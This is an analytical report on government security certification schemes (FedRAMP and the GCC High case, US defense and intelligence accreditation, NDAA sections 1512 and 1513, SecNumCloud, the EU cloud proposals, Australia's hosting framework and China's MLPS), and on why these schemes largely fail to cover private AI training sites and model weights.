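The most revealing known FedRAMP case is Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026 ProPublica published an investigation of it based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Several interviewees were anonymous, and Microsoft disputes much of the account, but some of the most important findings come from documents.

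GCC High took the agency path, with the Justice Department as sponsor. An outside assessor and the department each evaluated the product, and a senior department official approved it in early 2020. The department soon deployed it widely. The approval also put GCC High on FedRAMP's public marketplace as "in process", which was free advertising. FedRAMP received the application in April 2020.

FedRAMP's reviewers soon found that important material was missing. They wanted data flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where the system encrypts and decrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that anyone who intercepts data cannot read it. Microsoft told the reviewers that producing diagrams for every service would be too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. After several months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy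 that left out where encryption and decryption took place. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail.

John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams and called its requests a "rock fetching exercise". This may be partly fair, since a supplier cannot easily meet an unwritten requirement. But FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template, and the reviewers said Microsoft's diagrams never met it. People familiar with the technology said the problem was that Microsoft had built its cloud on decades-old code that its own engineers struggled to map.

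The outside assessors did not resolve the problem. Microsoft hired and paid them, as is standard under FedRAMP. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted in 2020 that they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns confidentially if they were unwilling to put them in official reports. This probably brought problems to light, but it also suggests that FedRAMP did not expect paid assessors to be candid in those reports. FedRAMP later put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the plan, stands by its assessment, and denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. Coalfire did not respond to ProPublica's written questions.

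In the summer of 2023, Chinese state-sponsored hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper, already authorized version of the product, and stole emails from senior officials including the commerce secretary. After a call from the White House, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, concluded that he had support for being firm. That October he ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start again if it still wanted authorization. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked visibility into the security gaps. That is about 11 hours a month over the three and a half years since April 2020, which is not much for a product this important.

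Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. The department would have been left responsible for an unauthorized product it could not easily remove. At a meeting in December 2023, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the evaluations the department and the assessor had already done. The department's chief information officer, who had approved GCC High in 2020, supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work. She joined Microsoft in 2025, and the company says her hiring was unrelated to her decisions about the product.

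FedRAMP got a new director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a different team. The team managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High, email and the Teams chat program. It found basic problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

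The same summary noted that refusing authorization would affect the agencies already using the product, and described approval with conditions and continued oversight as a "better value." FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, four years and eight months after the application arrived. It attached a report warning agencies of the deficiencies and of unknown risks.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", had never received the team's harsh findings, and had since met the conditions. In a public reply, *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting "flawed" and described the review as comprehensive and exhaustive. He noted that FedRAMP authorizations commonly come with a list of things still to fix. ProPublica agrees that conditions are not unusual, but found it unusual to approve a product when reviewers had been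 unable to examine most of it.

The GSA did not answer ProPublica's questions about GCC High but defended FedRAMP in general. It said that FedRAMP had strengthened its oversight since 2020, and denied that paying for an assessment creates an inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet their obligations. It also said that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. The 2024 White House memo had described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP would have the expertise to analyze and validate providers' claims.

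The GSA's narrower view fits the new certification classes, which also describe evidence and leave the judgment to agencies, though agencies often lack the staff to make it. FedRAMP itself had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million when ProPublica published its article. In July 2026, FedRAMP tested whether the providers of 662 certified services would answer an urgent message. At that staffing level, each employee would have about 28 services to oversee.

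FedRAMP was supposed to establish that GCC High was secure, but the evidence from its own reviewers indicates that it did not. This doesn't prove that GCC High was insecure, since a secure system can be poorly documented, and ProPublica did not report a break-in to that product.

The case also bears on foreign-control risk. In 2025 the Justice Department learned from an earlier ProPublica investigation that Microsoft used engineers based in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to do such work unless it granted a waiver. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan had not mentioned foreign engineers, but said it had told department officials about them before 2020. It has since ended the practice. An engineer in China is subject to Chinese law and pressure even if the employer is American. In years of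 review, an assessor, an agency and FedRAMP had not alerted the officials who needed to know about the arrangement.

### Refusing a supplier that agencies already depend on

FedRAMP gradually lost its ability to refuse GCC High. In 2020, a refusal would have inconvenienced one department that had just adopted the product. By 2024, other agencies were using it too, and so were defense contractors such as Boeing, because the Pentagon required its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards and Microsoft marketed GCC High as meeting them. A refusal would then have raised doubts about whether those contractors were complying with their contracts. Microsoft could sell the product throughout the review, so every year without a decision strengthened its position, whether or not the company was trying to delay.

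There is a case for FedRAMP's decision to certify GCC High. The Justice Department regarded the cloud as an improvement on the old government data centers, and moving everyone off GCC High could have created new security problems, so an official might reasonably have kept it. But the government could already keep using the product without vouching for it. An authorization to operate lets an official accept a known risk, and the Justice Department had signed one in 2020. FedRAMP could in principle have withheld its certificate while agencies continued under their own authorizations, but too many other rules and contracts had come to depend on the certificate.

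A refusal is therefore most credible before many agencies use the product. FedRAMP could set a firm deadline for missing evidence and stop more agencies from adopting the service until the evidence arrives. Agencies could keep a second supplier, which costs more but lets them drop the first. FedRAMP does threaten to withdraw certificates in simpler cases. When the providers of ten services failed to answer the July 2026 test, it announced that they would lose their certification unless they produced a plan to fix the problem. It named Accenture and CGI among them, so it was willing to embarrass large contractors. But answering an email is an easy requirement, and those providers could keep their certificates by meeting it.

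AI services may soon provide a harder test. According to Will, FedRAMP acknowledged in November that agencies were already widely using products with pilot certificates, and that it lacked data on the extent of that use. It had earlier removed a 12-month limit on those certificates and now expects pilot providers to move to the full rules, with assessment dates in March 2027. If ChatGPT or Gemini missed that deadline, FedRAMP's rules would call for revoking its certificate. Agencies might have trouble finding a replacement because only a few companies make the most capable models, and the longer agencies build their work around one model, the more a refusal would disrupt that work.

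## US defense and intelligence accreditation

The Defense Department and the US intelligence agencies run accreditation schemes designed to keep out hostile governments. Their rules cover who may enter a room, what signals may leak out of it, and who owns the company that works there. An AI data center that met all of them would be much harder to steal from than one with only a FedRAMP certificate. But the schemes apply only to government information, government contracts or classified material, and a private developer can train a very capable model without any of these.

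### Systems and rooms

The Defense Department sorts cloud services into Impact Levels according to the information they hold. Level 2 is for public information and other low-sensitivity material. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires agencies to protect, such as many technical drawings of military equipment. Level 5 is for more sensitive controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems, and Level 6 is for information classified up to secret. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist. The higher levels start from FedRAMP baselines and add controls, including limits on who may share the hardware or administer it.

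Inside the department, the controls come from Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). The committee wrote it for national security systems, but the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) confirms that the department applies it to all its systems. CNSSI 1253 draws on the same SP 800-53 catalog as FedRAMP, but unlike FIPS 200 it keeps the ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability separate. Suppose an official rates a file of weights high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability:

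FIPS 200: highest of (HIGH, MODERATE, LOW) = HIGH, so the file gets the high baseline throughout.

CNSSI 1253: the ratings stay (HIGH, MODERATE, LOW), one of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible combinations.

This suits a training site because the operator can spend heavily on keeping thieves out without also paying for the most reliable power supply.

The department's AI guide also recommends that officials review an AI system's outputs, at least whenever they reauthorize it, and consider whether the system needs a different rating. For example, a logistics office might buy a model to summarize repair logs and then discover that it can find flaws in encryption, which would make its outputs far more sensitive than anything the office had put in. Few security documents account for this possibility. However, the guide is advisory and covers only AI run by the department or on its behalf.

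Intelligence Community Directive 503 (ICD 503), issued in 2008, covers the intelligence agencies' own computer systems. It replaced a process built on fixed protection levels with one in which an official weighs the risks and decides whether to accept them. It also encourages agencies to reuse one another's assessments.

A companion directive, ICD 705, covers the rooms and buildings where people handle sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence that someone may see only after admission to a particular program. An agency must first agree that it needs the room. The builder then follows a security plan covering the design, workers and materials, and an accrediting official inspects the result. The walls must muffle conversation and resist or reveal a break-in. The room needs alarms and controlled entry, and any duct big enough to crawl through needs bars or similar protection.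 People normally leave their phones outside.

Computers also give off faint electromagnetic signals, and a nearby eavesdropper can sometimes reconstruct data from them. The government calls this problem and its remedies TEMPEST. A specialist decides whether a particular room needs metal shielding, filters on its cables, or only enough distance from the site's fence.

An AI data center would be difficult to accredit under ICD 705. It needs large openings for power and cooling, and its hardware fails so often that technicians constantly go in and out, each of whom would need a clearance or an escort. Security Level 5, a draft standard for private AI sites, nevertheless draws on these rules.

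### Companies and their owners

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information. A federal agency, or a contractor that already has a clearance, must sponsor the company for work that requires that access. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines the company's senior managers and looks for foreign ownership, control or influence.

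A company counts as under foreign influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct it in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work, whether or not that power has ever been used. The agency looks at shareholdings, debts, foreign income and foreign board members. A small foreign stake may require only a formal resolution by the board. A company under foreign control may need a proxy agreement, under which US citizens approved by the government vote the foreign owner's shares and the owner gives up most of its say in how the company is run. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 have nothing comparable, and a review like this would address much of the foreign-control risk at an AI data center. But the review exists to protect classified work, so a company that does none never goes through it.

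The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is for defense contractors that hold unclassified government information. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the program's three levels. Level 1 covers basic contract information, Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI), and Level 3 covers some of the most important CUI. Level 2 consists of the 110 requirements in NIST's SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails.

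SP 800-171 sets requirements for protecting the confidentiality of government information. A commercial model does not become government information just because the Defense Department rents it. A contractor could therefore score the full 110 on the network that holds its military drawings while storing the model's weights on another network that no one has assessed.

CMMC has also lost much of its independent checking, at least for now. From November 10, 2026, many Level 2 contractors would have had to hire an accredited outside assessor. On July 13 the department suspended that phase, citing the cost to small companies and a shortage of assessors. Contracting officers must also remove existing outside-assessor and Level 3 requirements from contracts, according to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog. Contractors must still meet the underlying requirements, but the department now relies on self-assessments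 and a limited number of government checks.

The department then asked contractors for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to figures relayed by SC Media in *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That majority is not very informative, since the respondents included the companies that would have paid for the assessments. By late October, a task force had outlined some short- and medium-term fixes (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). In December, a Florida assessment firm sued, arguing that the department had bypassed public rulemaking (DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues, *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, 2026). The firm has an obvious commercial interest but could still be right about the law. Contractors were already assessing themselves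 before CMMC existed, so the pause gives up the main thing the program added, which was outside assessment.

### Why the example site triggers none of them

| Scheme | What it examines | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Levels | A cloud service | Defense Department information in the service |
| CNSSI 1253 | A computer system | A national security system, or any Defense Department system |
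| ICD 503 | A computer system | Use by or for an intelligence agency |
| ICD 705 | A room or building | Sensitive compartmented information |
| CMMC | A contractor's network | A defense contract involving the government's unclassified information |
| Facility clearance | A company | Work that needs classified access, and a sponsor |

The example site has no government customer and no government information, so none of these schemes applies to it. A more capable model would not change that, because nothing in the right-hand column depends on what a model can do.

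Classification does not close the gap either. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, allows officials to classify only information that the government owns, controls, produces or has others produce for it. If the tenant's model found a way into a foreign army's communications, the discovery would be private information until the government acquired some control over it. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The government holds that the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about their design from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. If a model worked out such a design, its owner could therefore face strict rules on sharing the output, but that alone would not lead to accreditation of the data center.

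The tenant could voluntarily build to the ICD 705 specifications at its own expense, but no agency would have a reason to accredit the building or sponsor a clearance unless the tenant did classified work.

Many AI developers sell to the military. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). As with FedRAMP, the accredited system contains only a copy of the model and does not include the developer's own cluster.

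### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress took a step toward closing this gap in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. The annual defense act often includes AI provisions because it is one of the few bills that Congress reliably passes.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must deal with attacks specific to AI, such as tampering with a model, hiding malicious code in a saved model file, extracting a model by querying it many times, and planting instructions in the text a model reads. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by August 31, 2026.

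*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to write a framework for the physical and computer security of "covered" AI and to impose it on contractors through procurement rules. Covered AI means any AI system the department acquires and all the associated components used to develop and deploy it, including source code, model weights, methods and algorithms, training data, and the software used to evaluate the system. Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under an agreement with the department is a covered entity.

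The framework must address insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. It should give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest tier must offer protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". The department is to build it as an extension of existing frameworks, including CMMC, as far as possible.

Suppose the tenant of the example site sold its trillion-parameter model to the department. FedRAMP's assessors would look mainly at the servers that process the department's queries. Section 1513 would also cover the weights, the training data and the training methods, most of which are at the training site, so a contracting officer could reasonably require protection there too. The tenant might argue that the department had bought only access to a service and had not "acquired" the model, and the statute does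 not settle the point. If the department adopts this narrow reading in its rules, section 1513 loses most of its advantage over FedRAMP.

### Whose risk section 1513 counts

The stated purpose of Section 1513 is to reduce risks "to the Department of Defense from the use of such technologies". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, interprets the section as protecting the department while it adopts AI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the provision, likewise describes it as closing a gap in the protection of military AI systems.

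Other parts of the text are broader. Security must be proportional to the "national security or foreign policy risks" of a system being stolen or tampered with, and the department must weigh costs and benefits to the country as well as to itself. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the provision as concerned with risks to the department and to national security more generally.

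The two readings fit together if one separates what triggers the duty from how strict it is. A purchase by the department triggers the duty, and its strictness then depends partly on the harm to the nation. A model the department bought to draft travel memos could therefore deserve the highest tier if a rival could use the stolen weights to attack power grids. This corrects a weakness in the crop-report example, where the rating could leave out harm to the nation.

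But the trigger still excludes any model the department does not acquire. If a developer sells the department Model A and keeps a much stronger Model B for its own research, section 1513 does not cover Model B, even though it is the better target for a spy. Model B might benefit indirectly if both models sit on the same cluster or share training methods, but the developer could put them on separate clusters to save money. A developer that refused defense contracts would have no obligations under section 1513.

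Section 6601 of the same act directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This provision does not depend on a purchase and comes closer to protecting the wider national interest, but private developers are free to ignore the guidance.

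Neither Section 1512 nor Section 1513 does much about use risk. Vincent recounts how the department and Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the company's restrictions on military use of its models, particularly for surveillance and warfare. Perfect security would not have resolved the dispute, because it was about what an authorized user may do.

### Progress by December 2026, and the 2027 act

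Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), another law firm's note, points out that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework itself. The department only had to give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026, the same day the section 1512 policy was due. By early December, there was no public sign of a finished framework or of contract rules to enforce it. The department may have made progress in private, since the law requires it to report to congressional committees but not to publish the reports.

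Section 1513 may produce a slow or weak result. CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act but took effect only in late 2025, and section 1513 requires the department to build on it just as CMMC's outside assessments have stopped. The statute also requires the department to weigh security against the harm of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubt that this balance will favor security, given a January 2026 strategy memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth containing the line "speed wins".

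The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 act on December 8. Among its additions, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is a pilot program for software that automatically monitors the security of data in AI systems. That could help the department notice a leak, but a pilot is a long way from a requirement on every contractor. Until the bill becomes law, the 2025 wording of sections 1512 and 1513 stands. (A House subcommittee draft from May also had sections numbered 1512 and 1513, but the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* shows that they dealt with deploying models quickly and with autonomous weapons.)

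A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would go further by requiring companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to tell the department who has access to their model weights, recertify this every 90 days, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. The theft reports would fill a gap in FedRAMP's incident rules, but here too, only companies with a contract would have to file them.

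### The digital escorts

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China for the Defense Department's cloud systems, as in the GCC High case. This was a practical test of the Impact Levels, because those systems held information at Levels 4 and 5, some of which directly supported military operations. The engineers worked without logging in themselves, by passing instructions to "digital escorts", US-based workers with security clearances who entered the commands.

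Only the cleared escorts officially had access, but many of them lacked the skill to judge the commands they were entering. An escort would probably have run a program that an engineer described as a server repair, even if it also copied files. One escort told ProPublica that they trusted the engineers but could not really tell whether the work was malicious.

Microsoft said that the arrangement followed government rules, that its workers abroad had no direct access to customer data, and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. ProPublica did not identify a breach through the escorts. But a former chief information officer of the department said he had not known about the practice and probably should have. As with GCC High, Microsoft's security plan left out the engineers' location, although it mentioned escorted access.

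Within days of the story becoming public, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work, and Hegseth ordered a review. In August he announced a formal letter of concern to the company, an outside audit of the program and a separate investigation by the department. The department then changed its cloud rules to bar vendors from using personnel in China on its systems, and Congress put a similar ban into the fiscal 2026 defense act.

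A journalist discovered the foreign access, which accreditation had missed. The assessors may have correctly verified that every account holder had the right clearance, but that requirement did not cover the people who wrote the commands. A review of foreign ownership would not have caught the problem either, because Microsoft is an American company and the exposure came from its employing staff abroad.

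## National schemes that ask who controls the facility

A foreign owner can be a security problem even if nobody breaks in, so some governments have made ownership part of what they certify. France does this for cloud services, and Australia for companies that host government data. The European Union (EU) has debated for years whether to do the same. China's scheme starts from how badly a system's failure would harm the nation. These national schemes include the state's interests in their requirements, while SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 let each company decide whose losses to consider.

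### France's SecNumCloud

SecNumCloud is a qualification that ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, grants to cloud services. The first version in regular use dates from December 2016. The current version, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), mainly added protection against the laws of countries outside the EU.

If an American company ran the example site in France and rented its chips to the tenant as a cloud service, an American court could order the company to hand over the tenant's files. The company could comply without any access control failing.

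SecNumCloud deals with this partly by limiting who may own the provider. The provider's registered office, central administration and main establishment must all be in an EU country. A single non-EU entity may hold at most 24% of the capital or votes, and all non-EU entities together may hold at most 39%. If an American chipmaker owned 24% of a French provider and a Gulf investment fund owned 15%, the provider would pass:

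24% + 15% = 39%

If the fund bought one more percentage point, the provider would fail, even though neither shareholder exceeds the individual limit:

24% + 16% = 40%

The rules also forbid these shareholders from holding a veto or a contractual right to appoint most of the board, since either could give a small shareholder a lot of power.

A qualified provider can still use foreign technology, but a supplier from outside the EU, or under non-EU control, must be technically unable to obtain customers' data. Unless that supplier is itself qualified, the provider must also be able to keep the service running without it, either with the provider's own skills or with services available from at least two other companies. The provider must keep customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there.

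These rules would protect the weights at the example site, because they cover whatever customers entrust to the provider. But the ownership limits apply only to the provider, so an American laboratory could be the tenant of a fully qualified French site, and the US government could still order the laboratory to stop serving French hospitals. If the laboratory owned and ran the building itself, there would be no cloud service to qualify.

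SecNumCloud's protection against theft is harder to judge. Evaluation centers use a grid that lists every requirement and the minimum checks for each, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. This makes evaluation more uniform than under SOC 2, in which each company designs its own controls. But in a leaflet, ANSSI promises robustness against the most common cyberattacks, and a foreign intelligence service may use uncommon ones. ANSSI also warns that a qualified provider may sell unqualified services, so customers should require the qualified one in their contracts.

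One clause comes close to addressing the risk from how computing power is used. It requires the service to comply with the law on fundamental rights and respect EU values, including democracy and the rule of law, and an assessment may take into account the provider's links with a foreign government. Neither SOC 2 nor FedRAMP has a comparable requirement. But the clause applies to the provider's service and sets no requirements for what a tenant does with rented chips.

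### The stalled EU scheme

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created a framework for voluntary security certificates valid across the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been drafting a scheme for cloud services (EUCS) under this framework. Governments disagreed about whether EUCS should include ownership and legal rules like France's. France led those in favor, while the Netherlands, Ireland and Sweden were among those opposed.

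Supporters argued that a certificate would otherwise miss an important route to the data. Eurosmart, a digital security industry group, called for a top level named "High+" and for non-technical requirements in *EUCS and the Future of Cloud Certification*. Opponents feared that such rules would cut customers off from the best American services, raise costs and invite trade disputes. The scheme came off the agenda of the responsible expert group's June 2024 meeting. At the time, the Commission was still drafting guidance on how member states could handle sovereignty requirements themselves, according to Agence Europe's *Adoption of European cybersecurity certification scheme remains uncertain*. The EU had still not adopted EUCS in late 2026.

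On January 20, 2026, the Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would settle the argument by narrowing what certificates cover. Schemes would address only technical risks and stay voluntary unless another law made them compulsory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). Clifford Chance's *EU cyber reforms proposed including overhauled Cybersecurity Act* (2026) also describes the proposal as excluding sovereignty requirements from certification. An EUCS certificate would then be evidence of how well a cloud service resists attack, but not of who can give its owner orders.

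The same proposal dealt with risky suppliers and would have let the EU formally designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Member states have dropped that provision, according to Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) reported that Huawei and other Chinese equipment makers would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure. The European Parliament must also agree to the final text, so this could change.

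### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission moved the sovereignty question into a law on government purchasing. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on June 3, describes certification as "not suited for addressing sovereignty concerns" that go beyond technical security. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, of which these are the most relevant to foreign control:

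| Level | Who assesses the service | Can a non-EU country or company control the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider, with a national authority usually reviewing its evidence | Yes, with limited conditions |
| 2 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Yes, with safeguards against foreign access, disruption and sanctions |
| 3 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | Only if the Commission has approved the country |
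| 4 | An independent auditor, then a national authority | No |

Level 4 also requires that no foreign company have effective control over the development and maintenance of the software. EUCS would supply the technical part of the assessment. Levels 2 and 3 would require an EU certificate of at least "substantial" assurance, and Level 4 would require one of "high" assurance. National schemes would fill in until EUCS exists.

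Some of the criteria address failures that US schemes missed. From Level 2 upward, technical support must be "initiated and performed exclusively within the Union". The word "initiated" means this requirement would have covered Microsoft's digital escorts, whereas a rule only about where commands are typed would not have.

The provider would still pay its auditor, as in SOC 2, but the auditor could not have sold the provider related services in the previous 12 months, and its fee could not depend on the result. A national authority would receive the evidence as well as the auditor's opinion, and authorities in other member states could object before it recognized the service. This would give a lenient auditor less influence over the outcome, if the authorities have enough skilled staff to review the evidence.

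The biggest omission for an AI data center is hardware, which the annexes place "outside of the scope". A European company could fill a building with American chips and reach Level 4, even though the site would soon need replacement parts and a foreign government could block their export. US export rules already attach conditions to many foreign sites that use these chips.

The act's reach is also narrow. Every two years, member states would identify the public activities that help preserve public order and decide which of Levels 2 to 4 each one needs. Most other public bodies would need only Level 1. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026) estimates that about 70% of public-sector activity would stay at Level 1. It concludes that the act would probably preserve the status quo, partly because the big American providers could still qualify at Level 2. The example site has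 no public customer, so it would not need a level. Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later require some of them to do so.

A public buyer could also avoid the rules if no reasonable alternative existed or compliance cost far too much. Such an exception is hard to do without, but it recreates the problem that FedRAMP had with GCC High. The act does set a 12-month limit, which FedRAMP lacked, for moving to another service when an assessment requires it.

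On November 18, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the act as legislation in progress.

### Australia's Hosting Certification Framework

Australia requires providers to accept conditions instead of setting a fixed limit on foreign shareholdings. The government announced its hosting strategy in March 2019 and released the Hosting Certification Framework two years later. The framework applies to cloud companies and data center operators that hold sensitive government data, whole-of-government systems or information classified as PROTECTED. It also covers buildings and supply chains, which the newer FedRAMP rules mostly leave to others.

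The Australian Government's *Framework overview* describes two levels of certification. A Certified Strategic provider must let the government "specify ownership and control conditions". A Certified Assured provider faces financial penalties if it changes its ownership or control, and these help cover the government's cost of moving elsewhere. Strategic providers face higher penalties and must report more, according to the Australian Government's *Service Providers*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin noted that providers must also give assurances about foreign ownership, exposure to foreign law and any move outside Australia, both for themselves and for companies in their supply chains.

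The framework addresses a weakness of any one-time ownership check, since a company can be local when an assessor visits and foreign a year later. Suppose an agency would need A$20 million to move its data after a takeover, and the penalty is also A$20 million. The agency could leave without losing money. But if the foreign buyer expected to gain A$500 million from the deal, it would still be far ahead:

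500 million − 20 million = A$480 million

A penalty of this size therefore covers the cost of moving data out but does not prevent the takeover. That cost may be much smaller than the harm to the country if the new owner copied the data before it was moved. The Strategic level is stronger because the government can set ownership terms in advance.

The Australian government had planned to call the top level "certified sovereign" but changed the name after consultation, according to iTnews' *DTA spins up hosting certification regime*. The new name is more accurate, because the first four cloud providers certified at that level included Amazon Web Services, which has an American parent company (iTnews' *Govt certifies first four 'strategic' cloud providers*). Australia can require extensive commitments from an American company, but it cannot exempt the parent company from American law. If a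 US court order conflicted with the Australian conditions, Amazon would have to violate one of them.

Certified Strategic still appears to be current. In March 2026, the Australian Government Architecture, an official guide to the government's technology policies, listed it as the highest level.

### Whether control rules improve security

The case for these rules is that ordinary security controls do little against someone with a legal right to give orders. The European Commission argues that foreign laws can force the companies that dominate the European market to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their services. Nine days after the Commission published the Cloud and AI Development Act, a suspension abruptly made a leading American AI model unavailable, which Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* treats as proof of Europe's dependence. The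 dependence is real, but local ownership of data centers would not necessarily have helped. If an American laboratory controls the weights, a data center's European owner cannot keep the model running unless a contract allows it.

Encryption is a partial alternative to ownership rules. A tenant that holds its own keys can store model weights that the site's operator cannot read. However, the chips normally have to work on decrypted weights, so the operator may still be able to copy them. Encryption also cannot stop a foreign owner from switching off the power.

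Critics call the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act protectionist. Peters (2026) made that case in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, written for a trade association whose members include large American technology companies. The Commission's text partly supports the charge, since its stated aims include creating opportunities for smaller European providers. EU providers have a lot to gain, as their market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Members of the European Parliament want the act both to increase Europe's control over essential technology and to help its industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). But a rule that protects local companies can also reduce a security risk. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the act as a risk-based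 approach to purchasing that does not exclude non-EU providers as such.

A more serious objection is that excluding the largest providers could make theft easier. Suppose a foreign provider has a 1% chance each year of exposing the weights through a legal order and a 1% chance of losing them to hackers. A smaller local provider might remove the legal risk but have a 3% chance of losing the weights to hackers. Adding the chances gives a close approximation:

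Foreign provider: 1% + 1% = 2%

Local provider: 0% + 3% = 3%

With these invented numbers, the ownership rule makes the weights less safe. It would make them safer if the local provider's risk of being hacked were below 2%. Large providers can spend more on security, but they can still be breached. Chinese hackers stole US officials' emails from Microsoft's government cloud. The answer may also depend on the use. A government might sensibly accept a slightly higher risk of theft for its border checks if that greatly reduced the chance that another state could turn the checks off.

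Fixed shareholding limits measure control crudely. A foreign pension fund that owns 25% and never interferes would disqualify a SecNumCloud provider, while a foreign customer that supplies most of the provider's revenue would not. Under the EU proposal, auditors would also look at commercial and financial links that could influence strategic decisions. That is closer to the review behind a US facility clearance, or to the US government's review of foreign investment in data centers, which WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to plan for. Such reviews can detect more kinds of foreign influence, but they leave more to an official's judgment, and their results are harder for companies to predict.

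### China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme

China's Multi-Level Protection Scheme grades computer systems by the harm their failure would cause. Official opinions laid its foundations in September 2004 (translated in DigiChina's *Implementation Opinions Concerning the Information Security Multi-Level Protection System*, 2004), and formal rules followed in 2007. According to DataGuidance, the Ministry of Public Security runs the scheme, which it updated in 2019, and local police enforce it. The current grading guide, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Information security technology* (2020), took effect on November 1, 2020.

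The grade depends on who would suffer and how badly. Alibaba Cloud's *Appendix 2*, a Chinese cloud company's summary of the scheme, defines Level 3 as covering damage that would "cause harm to national security" or seriously harm social order and the public interest. Level 4 covers "serious harm to national security", and Level 5 "particularly serious harm to national security". The grades for harm beyond individual people and organizations are:

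| Who suffers | Harm | Serious harm | Particularly serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

A system is at Level 2 if the damage would seriously harm only individual people or organizations, and at Level 1 if that harm would be less serious.

The American standard FIPS 199 gives an emergency dispatch system and a model that could decide a war the same overall level, whereas China's scheme might put the dispatch system at Level 3 and the model at Level 5, with stricter requirements for the model.

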